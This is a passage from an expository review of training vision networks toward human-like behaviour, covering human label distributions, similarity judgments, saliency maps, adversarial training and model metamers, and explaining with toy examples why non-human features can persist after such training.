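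Error consistency is also noisy. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 comparison of 52 networks with people and confirmed that people agree with each other more than networks agree with people. But every network's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. In their simulations, the interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, which is roughly the gap between people and machines in that comparison. They advise using at least 1,000 images per observer and aiming for an accuracy of around 75 percent. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unusual images for large vision models, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models against people, which leaves plenty of room to improve.

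### Training on human answers

The most direct penalty compares answers, and the preference training of chatbots belongs to this family too. An ordinary label gives all the weight to one class, even when the picture is ambiguous. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, replaced such labels with the spread of answers that people gave. They had 2,571 online participants sort the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs into the ten classes. The photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so people disagree about some of them. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, holds 511,400 judgments, about 51 per photograph. The loss is

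$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{c} p_{\text{hum}}(c \mid x_j)\,\log p_\theta(c \mid x_j)$$

where $p_{\text{hum}}(c \mid x_j)$ is the share of people who put image $x_j$ in class $c$, and $p_\theta(c \mid x_j)$ is the probability the network assigns to that class. If 30 of 50 people call a picture a cat, 15 a dog and 5 a frog, the loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An ordinary label would reward a network for being certain of "cat", but this loss punishes it heavily.

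Here the human penalty has replaced the task loss. It specifies ten probabilities for each training image but not how the network arrives at them, so the network could get the 0.3 for "dog" from a faint ripple or from a dog-like muzzle.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs this way. Average accuracy rose from 83.5 to 84.5 percent on 50,000 other CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 49.4 to 51.4 percent on pictures of related but unfamiliar things, such as zebras, for which "horse" counted as the correct answer. The networks also became much less confident when they were wrong, and they resisted adversarial attacks better even without adversarial training.

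The researchers then tested whether the gains depended on human answers. They took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and continued training them in different ways. One alternative was mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and uses no information about when people are unsure. The table gives the loss against the human answers, so lower numbers mean a closer fit to people.

| Network design | More training on ordinary labels | Mixup | Training on human answers |
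|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| ResNet (pre-activation) | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| VGG | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| PyramidNet | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Training on human answers gave the best fit to people's uncertainty in all four designs, though the fit to ordinary labels was slightly worse (for DenseNet, a loss of 0.17 instead of 0.14). Mixup gave DenseNet most of the same improvement but barely helped PyramidNet. So at least in some designs, a network can look nearly as uncertain as people without having learned about uncertainty from them.

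In *Setting Up for Failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) deliberately trained networks to make mistakes. In their task, which comes from research on visual memory, a person sees two coloured items, waits, and then reports the colour of the item at a given location. People sometimes report the other item's colour, a "swap error", and do so more often when the items were close together. Networks trained only to do the task well didn't make these errors, even with noise added or with the items closer together than in training.

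Radmard and colleagues trained their network on the whole distribution of responses, with a method borrowed from image generators. They took a target response, added noise to it in small steps, and penalised the network's squared error in undoing each step. The penalty covers only the output, two numbers that stand for a point on a colour wheel. The output is $x = W_x r$, where $r$ lists the firing rates of all the network's units and $W_x$ is a fixed matrix, so the penalty doesn't directly constrain any activity that leaves $x$ unchanged. People cannot supply enough responses for this kind of training, so the responses came from a statistical model of swap errors, which they tuned by hand and did not fit to a particular experiment.

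The networks reproduced the intended rate of swap errors fairly well. Networks trained on the realistic pattern, with more swaps between nearby items, developed internal activity that resembled recordings from macaques, while networks trained with no swaps, or with equally frequent swaps at every distance, did not. This supports the view that training on behaviour changes what happens inside a network, though the case is small, with two items and one biologically inspired design. The training also reproduced human errors in detail, which is a much stronger constraint than making alien errors rarer.

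### Training on human similarity judgments

A penalty can also apply to a network's representations. People have no list of activations to compare with the network's, so researchers usually compare which things people and the network treat as alike. The largest source of human data is the THINGS collection of 1,854 object photographs. Participants saw three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out, about 4.7 million times in total.

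To turn a network's representations into choices, researchers take the inner product of two images' representations as their similarity, $S_{a,b}$. The odd one out is whichever image does not belong to the most similar pair. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, give the probability that a network picks image $a$ as

$$p(a \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{S_{b,c}/T}}{e^{S_{a,b}/T} + e^{S_{a,c}/T} + e^{S_{b,c}/T}}$$

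where $T$, the temperature, controls how decisive the choices are. The loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the choices people actually made.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports that one ordinary vision model represents lizards much like some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a model gives a similarity of 2 to a lizard and a leafy plant, 1 to the lizard and a dog, and 0 to the dog and the plant, and that the temperature $T$ is 1. The exponentials of these similarities are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the model picks the dog as the odd one out with probability 0.67, the plant with 0.24 and the lizard with 0.09. If a person picks the plant, the loss is $-\log 0.24$, or about 1.4. If training swaps the first two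 similarities, the probability of picking the plant rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to about 0.4.

The loss depends only on the differences between the three similarities. Adding the same amount to all three doesn't change it, and neither does rotating all the representations together, because rotation preserves inner products. The judgments therefore constrain which images lie close together but not which patterns the network uses to place them there. A lizard could end up beside a dog because the network detects legs and eyes, or because it has learned to give less weight to greenness.

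Human disagreement limits how well any network can match human choices. When 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets, one person's choice matched the most common choice of the others only 67.8 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

Many researchers leave the network alone and fit a matrix that stretches and recombines its finished representations until they match the human choices. This improves the match without changing anything the network detects, and Avitan and Golan find that it can even make it hard to tell which network produced a given set of choices. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues use it only as a preparatory step. Their method, AligNet, starts with a large image model, fits such a transformation to the THINGS judgments, and treats the result as a teacher that stands in for people. The teacher then judges new triplets from ImageNet, each with two images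 from one cluster of related pictures and one image from another. Finally, they adjust the parameters of other networks, the students, to minimise

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{3} q_{s,k}\,\log\frac{q_{s,k}}{r_{s,k}} \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert \theta^{*} - \theta \rVert_2^2$$

For each of $B$ triplets, $q$ holds the teacher's three probabilities and $r$ the student's. The first term is zero when they agree. The second term penalizes moving the student's parameters away from $\theta^{*}$, their values before this training. A larger $\lambda$ therefore keeps the student less human-like, the opposite of its effect in the general form. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues include the second term to preserve the fine structure of what the student had already learned. Presumably it also helps preserve any non-human features the student had.

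They tested the students on new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. On triplets from broadly different categories, the original models matched the majority human choice between 36.1 and 57.4 percent of the time, and the trained ones between 65.7 and 68.6 percent. Individual people matched it 61.9 percent of the time, less often than the trained models. Agreement improved less on finer distinctions within a category. Most of the original models matched the majority between 46.0 and 57.7 percent of the time, and the trained ones between 58.9 and 62.9 percent, still below the 65.9 percent for individual people. Training also made the models' uncertainty correlate more strongly with how long people took to answer, although the loss doesn't include response times. On the broad triplets, the correlation rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

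Accuracy mostly improved too. When the students learned new classes from a single labelled example, 32 of 40 comparisons improved after training. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong and people don't, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is unusually direct evidence that a penalty on similarity can reduce non-human errors that it does not target. The weak point is that the human data are mostly second-hand. People judged the THINGS photographs, but the students learned from the teacher's predictions of people's judgments.

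Neuroscientists also optimise networks to predict brain activity, as Muttenthaler and colleagues note in their survey. The training penalty measures the gap between recorded responses to an image and the responses predicted from the network's activations, so it constrains only what the recordings capture. A closer match to brains does not necessarily make a network's errors more human. CORnet-S was designed largely to predict neural activity, but Geirhos and colleagues found that its error consistency with people on conflict images was 0.066, no better than ResNet-50's. The two networks' error consistency with each other was 0.711. Because CORnet-S was trained on ordinary labels, not brain recordings, this result only indirectly tests penalties that use recordings.

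### Training on how people use the input

A network can also pay a penalty for looking in the wrong place. In a project called ClickMe, people highlighted the parts of objects that matter for recognising them. They marked the faces of animals, for example, and the wheels and fronts of cars. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, used these maps, which cover nearly 200,000 ImageNet images, to train networks with a method called the neural harmonizer. Its loss is

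$$\lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big\lVert \big(z(P_i(g(f_\theta, x)))\big)^{+} - \big(z(P_i(\phi))\big)^{+} \Big\rVert_2 \;+\; L_{\text{task}}(f_\theta, x, y) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

$g(f_\theta, x)$ is a map of how strongly each pixel of image $x$ affects the output of the network $f_\theta$, and $\phi$ is the human map for the same image. The trainer computes the network's map from gradients. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks both maps to the $i$-th of $N$ scales, so they don't have to match pixel by pixel. $z$ rescales each map to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The last term is the ordinary penalty on large parameters.

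The human map records where people look for evidence, but not what they see there. A network that recognised a monkey by the fine grain of the fur on its face would satisfy the penalty just as well as one that recognised it by the arrangement of its eyes and mouth.

To measure the result, Linsley and colleagues attacked each network with the smallest alteration that changed its answer. They recorded its size, which they call perturbation tolerance, and how closely its location matched the ClickMe map, which they call adversarial alignment. Across 283 networks from the preceding decade, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to need larger alterations to be fooled (a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and tolerance), but those alterations fell less often on the parts people use (−0.53 between accuracy and alignment).

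Harmonized networks avoided this trade-off. Successful attacks on them aligned better with the human maps than attacks on any other network, and typically distorted only the monkey's face. The method also keeps accuracy about the same or raises it slightly. Its effect on the evidence is more complicated. The remaining errors look more reasonable, because a distorted face gives a person reason to be unsure too, but the training penalty directly targets the property that makes them look that way.

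Another method with a similar aim is to change the training images. Geirhos and colleagues compared networks trained on different amounts of Stylized-ImageNet, in which each photograph keeps its object's shape but takes on the texture of an unrelated picture. The labels stay the same and the loss is the ordinary one. Because texture no longer predicts the label, the network has to rely on other features, which could be the whole outline, as with people, or just local fragments of edges.

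Shape bias was 21.4 percent in a network trained on ordinary images, 34.7 percent in one trained with some restyled data, and 81.4 percent in the one trained with the most. Error consistency with people ($\kappa$) on conflict images rose from 0.068 to 0.098 and then 0.195, which closes nearly half the gap to the 0.331 that people reach with each other. Some of this gain probably follows from higher accuracy alone. A network that gives more shape answers is by definition more accurate on these images, and this raises the limit that its low accuracy had placed on $\kappa$.

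### Adversarial training

Adversarial training also works by altering the training images, but the alterations depend on the network's current weaknesses. It seeks parameters that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's search for the most damaging change $\delta$, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Solving the inner part exactly is too hard, so the trainer takes a few gradient steps that increase the loss, pulls $\delta$ back whenever it exceeds $\varepsilon$, and then updates the parameters. The trainer has to repeat the attack for every batch of images, because a change that fooled the network earlier may no longer fool it.

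Adversarial training is human-like training only indirectly, through the labels and the assumption that no change smaller than $\varepsilon$ would alter a person's answer. It uses no records of what people look at, what they find similar, or how unsure they are. It also does not directly teach the network to ignore larger changes that people would ignore, such as repainting a car.

Adversarial training can make networks much more tolerant of adversarial perturbations. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, it did so while lowering accuracy on ordinary photographs by only a few points. The loss of accuracy can be much larger on ImageNet. Linsley and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an average tolerance of 23.95, compared with 14.69 for a harmonized one, but that the harmonized network was 14 percent more accurate. Attacks on the adversarially trained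 networks matched the human maps only moderately and altered the background at least as much as the object.

Scale can give networks similar resistance without adversarial training. The most accurate network that Linsley and colleagues tested, a very large vision transformer, was about as hard to fool as their adversarially trained ResNets and about 22 percent more accurate. Yet its adversarial alignment was −0.15, meaning that successful attacks tended to fall on parts of the picture that people consider unimportant.

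## How odd errors can disappear while the features behind them stay

Human-like regularization can remove odd errors but leave odd features in place if two networks can score equally well on the penalty while detecting and using different features. This can happen in three ways. The penalty may not cover some inputs, the training may change only the last step of the computation, or an odd feature may be outweighed by a human one on nearly every image while still contributing to each decision.

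### Same answers, different insides

Suppose $s$ is the evidence from an object's shape and $t$ is the evidence from its texture, with positive values pointing to "cat". Network A stores $s$ in one hidden unit and $t$ in another, and outputs $1.1s + t$. Network B stores $s+t$ and $s-t$, and outputs $1.05(s+t) + 0.05(s-t)$, which also equals $1.1s + t$. The two networks give the same output for every input, even though no hidden unit in one matches a hidden unit in the other.

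Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how far this freedom extends in networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps. Such a network computes $W_2 W_1 x$, where $W_1$ turns the input $x$ into the hidden representation and $W_2$ is the readout, which turns that representation into an answer. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

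so the hidden representation can change completely as long as the readout changes to match. If the hidden layer is wide enough, almost any hidden representation will do. To make the point, Braun and colleagues picked a solution to a small learning task in which the hidden representations of the items, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant.

This freedom does no harm by itself. Networks A and B use the same features but store them differently, and they would make the same odd errors because they respond equally to texture.

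The trouble comes from inputs unlike the training data. Suppose some combination of pixel values is zero in every training image. The weights on that combination can then take any value without changing any training answer, but they can change the output by any amount on a new image where the combination is not zero. Braun and colleagues' formula for the full set of solutions has a separate term for these weights, which the training data do not constrain.

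They also find conditions under which this freedom mostly disappears. All the solutions with the smallest possible weights give the same pattern of similarities between inputs. Networks whose answers are robust to random noise in their weights also have to use representations that fit the task, although good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs don't require this. Engineers often do penalise large weights, so this gives some support to the expectation that trained networks end up alike. The proofs cover only linear networks with two layers of weights, and the support for nonlinear ones comes from simulations.

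There is a sharper result for classifiers and language models. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models that assign a vector $f(x)$ to each input and a vector $g(y)$ to each possible answer, and compute the probability of an answer as

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

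They start from a known theorem. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every answer to every input, and the vectors point in enough different directions to span the whole space, then one model's representations are a linear transformation of the other's, meaning they differ only by rotation, stretching and mixing.

Two models can give nearly identical outputs and still represent their inputs differently. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, while no linear transformation turns one model's representations into the other's. Their construction shuffles the positions of the answer vectors and moves each input's vector along with its right answer. Each input keeps its top answer but gets new neighbours among the wrong ones. Lengthening the answer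 vectors then makes both models more certain, so the probabilities of the wrong answers, the only part of the output that the shuffle affects, shrink towards zero. They saw something similar in real classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, some of which performed about equally well with substantially different representations.

Labels that reward a network for being certain are therefore a poor way to fix its representations. The spread of human answers that Peterson and colleagues trained on should work better, because it also contains information about the wrong answers. But about 51 judgments per photograph are too few to estimate how often people give a one-in-a-thousand answer.

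### Inputs the penalty does not cover

If two features predict the same label for every training image, a penalty on the network's answers is the same whichever feature it uses. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested this situation in *What shapes feature representations?* They made simple images of an object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on sets of these images in which two of the three properties predicted the label perfectly. Then they froze each network and trained a linear classifier, called a decoder, to predict each property from its activations.

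The networks did not treat the two properties equally. Colour was much easier to decode than shape when those two predicted the label, and shape was easier than texture when those two did. The same order held in untrained networks, so the preference seems to come from the network's design and starting state. (Texture came last in these drawings, unlike in photographs from ImageNet, so the order depends on the material.)

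A network can even rely on the less predictive of two features. In another experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 binary digits containing an easy feature and a hard one that took several steps to compute. The network relied on the easy feature even when it predicted the label only 80 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the hard one.

For human-like regularization, the choice of images therefore matters as much as the choice of penalty. If the human feature and an easier one agree on the photographs used for the penalty, a model can satisfy it with either. Someone has to supply images where the two features disagree, which requires suspecting the easier feature in advance. Restyled photographs, for instance, separate shape from texture, but they wouldn't necessarily separate shape from a faint ripple that the restyling preserved.

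### A new readout on old layers

Training can also make a network's answers more human by changing only the readout. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took networks trained in the ordinary way and replaced the last layer with one trained on images where the misleading clue no longer predicted the label. They left every earlier layer unchanged.

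They applied this to the ResNet-50 whose shape bias was 21.4 percent. A new last layer trained on the restyled photographs of Stylized-ImageNet raised it to 34.0 percent, almost the same as the 34.7 percent of a network whose layers were all trained on a mixture of ordinary and restyled photographs. From shape bias alone, no one could have told which of the two networks had changed below the last layer. The new last layer also reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0 to 65.1 percent.

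However, the new readout achieved only about a fifth of the gain that Geirhos and colleagues got from training a whole network only on restyled photographs. A modest shift towards human behaviour seems possible with the old features, but a large one apparently needs changes deeper in the network. This gives some support to the view that human-like training changes the features.

Conversely, a network's features may become more human while its errors on conflict images do not. Another ResNet-50 was trained first on the mixture and then on ordinary photographs alone. Its shape bias ended up at 20.5 percent, no higher than an ordinary network's, but it did better on other image sets and transferred better to a different task. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that it had learned better shape features but that its last layer still gave more weight to texture.

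Avitan and Golan studied the same problem with human similarity judgments. They asked whether researchers can still identify a vision model from how well it matches people after fitting a linear map on top of it.

The researchers took 20 vision models of varied designs and fitted a separate map for each one to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices. They then tuned each fitted model until its choices varied as much as people's do. Each model in turn stood in for the human participants and produced artificial choices. The researchers fitted new maps to these choices for all 20 models, including the one that had produced them, and tested how well each model predicted choices about images left out of the fitting. The model that produced the choices should predict them best, because its features generated them.

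They ran 600 such contests for each of 18 dataset sizes. With a few thousand choices to learn from, the right model won less than 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. It won less than half the time with 100,000 choices, and less than 80 percent of the time even with 4.2 million. When they added ten more models, its win rate levelled off near 70 percent. One model, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, often won contests in which another model had produced the choices. Giving every model a map with the same number of adjustable parameters did not help.

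The contests were also unreliable at identifying the broad family a model came from. Avitan and Golan grouped the models in the larger set by whether they had learned from labels, from images alone or from images paired with text. Even with 4.2 million choices, the winner came from the right family only 73.7 percent of the time.

A likely reason is that the fitting makes the models more alike. It moved all of them towards the arrangement of objects in VICE, a model built directly from the human choices. Models that moved a long way tended to produce choices that other models predicted better than they did. Less flexible maps kept the models easier to tell apart but predicted people less well.

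This is strong evidence that close agreement with people, once a flexible map has been fitted, is a poor guide to the underlying features. It isn't evidence about what happens when training adjusts a whole network, because Avitan and Golan froze the features and fitted only the map. The right model also still won far more often than chance, so the fit reduced the differences between models without removing them. Besides disguising a feature, a linear map can remove its influence. If the map gives a texture direction zero weight, texture stops affecting the similarity judgments, even though the layers below still compute it.

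Researchers who compare networks by connecting them face the same difficulty. In model stitching, they join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained connector and check whether the hybrid still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) cites work in which hybrids worked even though the two networks had learned to use different visual cues, and agrees that this impression of similarity is "misleading".

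### Outvoted but still counted

An odd feature can also keep a large say in every decision and almost never show it. A toy model with made-up numbers makes this easy to see. Each image belongs to one of two classes, cat or dog. Let $S$ be $+1$ if the shape looks like a cat and $-1$ if it looks like a dog, and let $T$ be the same for the texture. Shape matches the correct label in 90 percent of images and texture in 95 percent. Given the label, the two are independent, meaning that whether one matches says nothing about whether the other does. People follow shape. The network computes

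$$\text{score} = w_S\, c\, S + w_T\, T$$

and answers "cat" if the score is positive. Here $w_S$ and $w_T$ are the weights on shape and texture, and $c$ is the strength of the shape, which is 1 in a clear image and lower if the outline is blurred or partly hidden.

Suppose ordinary training has produced weights of 1.0 for shape and 1.1 for texture. Whenever the two disagree, texture wins and the network contradicts people. They disagree when exactly one of them matches the label, which happens in a share of images equal to

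$$0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95 = 0.14$$

The network contradicts people on 14 percent of images. In 9.5 percent of images the network is right and the shape is misleading, and in 4.5 percent it makes a mistake that people would not make.

Human-like regularization changes the weights to 1.1 for shape and 1.0 for texture. On clear images shape now always wins, so the contradictions disappear. Accuracy on those images drops from 95 to 90 percent because the network now shares people's mistakes. Yet texture's share of the total weight falls only from 52 to 48 percent, and texture still decides the answer whenever $1.1c < 1.0$, which happens when the shape strength $c$ is below about 0.91.

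Say that 1 percent of images are that unclear, that shape and texture conflict in them as often as elsewhere, and that a person who looks carefully still goes by the shape. The network then contradicts people on 1 percent of 14 percent of images, or 0.14 percent. If contradictions occur at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ randomly chosen images is $1-(1-p)^n$. To make that chance 95 percent, a tester needs

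$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-p)}$$

This comes to about 20 images before the training and about 2,140 after. If the tester counts only alien errors in the strict sense, the numbers are about 65 and 6,660. Either way, the training makes the evidence about a hundred times harder to find but reduces the weight on texture by less than a tenth. This happens because an answer shows only which side of the sum is larger, so a small shift in the weights that makes shape outweigh texture removes all the contradictions on clear images.

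However, a tester who suspects that the network relies on texture could recover the evidence using about 20 images with blurred outlines, because the network's answers still differ from people's on 14 percent of images with a shape strength below 0.91.

Some real networks come close to computing one weighted sum of two features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite pictures, where 95 percent of the birds appeared against the matching background of water or land. A network's score for each class was roughly its score for the background alone plus its score for the bird alone. On the group of pictures where the network did worst, its accuracy was 73.8 percent. With a plain grey background in place of the water or land, it was 93.7 percent. So the network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background could still outweigh them.

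### What broader coverage does

The same toy model supplies a good reply. Suppose the training enforces human answers on unclear images as well, down to a shape strength of $s$. Shape then has to win even when its contribution is only $s\,w_S$, which requires

$$w_T < s\, w_S$$

The texture weight has to be less than $s$ times the shape weight, so texture's share of the total has to be less than $s/(1+s)$. The smaller the value of $s$ that training reaches, the less influence texture can keep.

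The table shows the results, with each texture weight set at its limit in the last two rows. The figures in those rows are based on the assumption that the unclear 1 percent of images have shape strengths spread evenly between 0 and 0.91.

| Where the training enforces human answers | Weights (shape, texture) | Texture's share of the weight | Images with a contradiction | Images needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
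|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.0, 1.1 | 52% | 14% | 20 |
| Clear images only | 1.1, 1.0 | 48% | 0.14% | 2,140 |
| Down to a strength of 0.5 | 1.0, 0.5 | 33% | 0.077% | 3,890 |
| Down to a strength of 0.1 | 1.0, 0.1 | 9% | 0.015% | 19,450 |

Most of the misleading improvement comes from the first step, where contradictions become a hundred times rarer but texture keeps nearly all its weight. After that, contradictions and texture's weight fall at more similar rates. Between the second row and the last, texture's share falls about fivefold and the number of images a tester needs rises about ninefold. In the last row, a test is likely to find no contradictions partly because the model relies much less on texture.

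More general results agree with this. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that two models that match on a task need to share only the information the task requires, and may differ in everything else. A more fine-grained task leaves them less room to differ, and when the task is to reconstruct the whole input, matching in function is the same as matching in representation. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between models, based on the logarithms of their probabilities, so that unlikely answers count too. They prove that models close by this measure must have similar representations. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations, which gives some reason to expect less hidden divergence in large models.

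It is less clear how well the reply carries over to real training. People's answers become unreliable as an outline fades. At a shape strength of 0.1, many people would guess or fall back on texture themselves, so there would be no clear human answer to enforce. The toy network also has one fixed weight for texture, so whatever it learns from blurred cats applies to half-hidden cats too. A deep network can combine its features differently in different conditions, so it might learn to discount texture only in blurred pictures. Training would then have to cover each way a shape can be unclear, separately for each odd feature.

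### Features that no longer affect the answer

Even if training reduces the weight on an odd feature to zero, the layers below may still compute it. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify images by one property, such as shape, when texture and colour were unrelated to the label. After training, the irrelevant properties were harder to decode than they had been from an untrained network, but they could still be decoded with better-than-chance accuracy.

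In the experiments with binary strings, a decoder could recover the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but could recover the hard one reliably only when the network was using it. Ordinary networks readily learn non-robust features, so these may also remain decodable when unused, but Hermann and Lampinen did not test them.

Kirichenko and colleagues later found that features persisted in a harder case. They trained networks on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a more difficult image, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. Either half was enough to predict the label perfectly in training. The networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 0 percent on the worst group of test pictures, in which the halves disagreed. A decoder could still identify the kind of image in the bottom half from the network's last convolutional layer with high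 accuracy, except when it was a photograph of a car or a truck.

A network doesn't necessarily use every feature that can be decoded from it. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from the upper layers of untrained networks, which hadn't learned to use it for anything. Residual divergence matters for errors only if the features involved still affect the output. A dormant feature is a smaller worry, though it could start to matter again if someone retrains the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did deliberately.

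The opposite mistake is also possible, because a feature can be hard to see even when a network fully uses it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to compute two features of the same input and give them as separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits added up to an odd number. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs. But the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in its last hidden layer, and the hard feature barely showed in a plot of the two main directions of variation.

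Features that a network learned earlier also tended to have stronger representations, even when networks trained in different orders behaved much the same. Human-like training often starts from a network that has already learned from ordinary labels, as AligNet does, so the features from that earlier training may stay strongly represented. This is a guess based on small networks and abstract tasks, and Lampinen and colleagues note that the architecture, the optimiser and the task can weaken or even reverse these biases.

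Similarity scores between networks have this problem too. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both an easy and a hard feature, and its pattern of similarities between inputs closely resembled that of a network trained on the easy feature alone. Similarly, a network that used both a human-like feature and an odd one could score well on similarity to people if the human-like feature dominated its representations. To check whether the odd feature still matters, researchers need to change it in the input and see whether the output changes, or, as studies of model metamers do, build inputs that leave a network's activations almost unchanged and ask people what they see.

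## Whether vision models trained to be human-like still differ inside

Researchers can look for differences that survive human-like training by building images for a network and showing them to people. If two images produce almost the same activations inside the network, but people recognise a dog in one and see only noise in the other, the network is ignoring something that people use. This can happen even if the network labels every ordinary photograph correctly, so the test still works after training has removed the odd errors.

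### The metamer test

Two lights can contain different mixtures of wavelengths and still look identical, because the eye has only three types of colour sensor and both lights affect them equally. Vision scientists call such lights metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to artificial networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural input at a chosen layer.

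1. Pass a natural image through the network and record its activations at the chosen layer.
2. Create a second image out of random noise, so that it does not start out closer to one kind of object than another.
3. Measure how far the second image's activations are from the recorded ones.
4. Change the second image's pixels slightly in the direction that shrinks this distance, and leave the network's parameters alone.
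5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 24,000 rounds, halving the largest permitted change every 3,000 rounds.

The distance in step 3 is

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

where $A$ lists the activations for the natural image and $A'$ those for the synthetic one. If a layer had only two units, with activations of 3 and 4 for the natural image and 3 and 3.5 for the synthetic one, the difference would have length 0.5 and $A$ would have length 5, so the distance would be 0.1.

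A metamer's activations never match the original's perfectly, so Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. The match had to be closer than chance would explain, judging by three measures of similarity and a million random pairs of training examples. The network also had to give both images the same label.

In the tested networks, each layer computes its activations from the layers before it, so two images that produce the same activations at one layer also match at every later layer. They can still differ at earlier layers. A change to an image that leaves a layer's activations the same is an invariance of that layer. Any system that recognises objects needs some invariances, since a dog is still a dog in different light. If a network has only invariances that people share, people should be able to recognise its metamers.

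Feather and colleagues asked people to name what they saw, not to judge whether the metamer looked identical to the original. People can tell two photographs apart by details irrelevant to what they show, and a network trained only to sort objects doesn't need to keep those details. Naming is therefore the more lenient test. If people can name the original but not its metamer, they can certainly tell the two apart.

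### What metamers reveal that errors miss

An adversarial example is an altered image that people see as the same as the original but the network does not. An unrecognisable metamer is the opposite case, in which the network responds the same way to two images that people see as different. Human-like training mostly addresses the adversarial mismatch, because it trains the network to give human answers on photographs and altered photographs. The training set never includes noise that the network responds to as it would to a dog, so nothing in the loss discourages that response.

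After its human-like training, the toy classifier of cats and dogs above adds 1.1 times the shape evidence to 1.0 times the texture evidence. A clear photograph of a cat, with one unit of each, scores 2.1. If texture can vary in strength, an image with no outline and 2.1 units of cat texture also scores 2.1. The network gives the same label as people on every clear photograph, but a search that starts from noise and aims for a score of 2.1 could easily produce fur with no cat outline. Unlike someone who designs restyled or blurred test images, a tester who runs this search doesn't have to suspect texture beforehand.

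The result also depends on the layer. If an earlier layer keeps shape and texture in separate units, a metamer for that layer has to match both, and people would recognise the cat. The layer at which people stop recognising metamers is therefore where the network starts to discard information that people need.

Passing the test is less informative than failing it. A network that merely copied its input would pass, because its only metamers would be the original images. Failing shows that a network's features aren't enough to explain how people recognise things, though the brain could still have those features.

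### What people could recognise

The visual experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a mask of random noise for another 300, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Each participant saw each of the 400 photographs once, either in its original form or as a metamer from one layer of a network. There were 12 such experiments, with 270 participants in the final analysis, each of whom had to get at least 15 of 16 very easy check trials right. People correctly named about 89 percent of natural photographs in a laboratory pilot, and at least that percentage online.

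Feather and colleagues began with five image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Metamers from the early layers looked much like the original photographs, and people named them easily. People's recognition then fell from layer to layer until it was close to the 6 percent expected from guessing. The networks still labelled the metamers as accurately as the natural photographs. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. Five more networks trained on larger datasets gave the same result.

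These networks were among the best available models of the brain's visual system. When the experiments began, four of the first five ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th and 11th on a standard benchmark of how well models predict neural activity.

The same thing happened with sound, in two networks trained to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip of speech. Participants (120 across all the sound experiments) typed the word they heard, choosing from 793 words. They did well on natural speech but much worse on metamers from the later layers, and those metamers sounded like noise.

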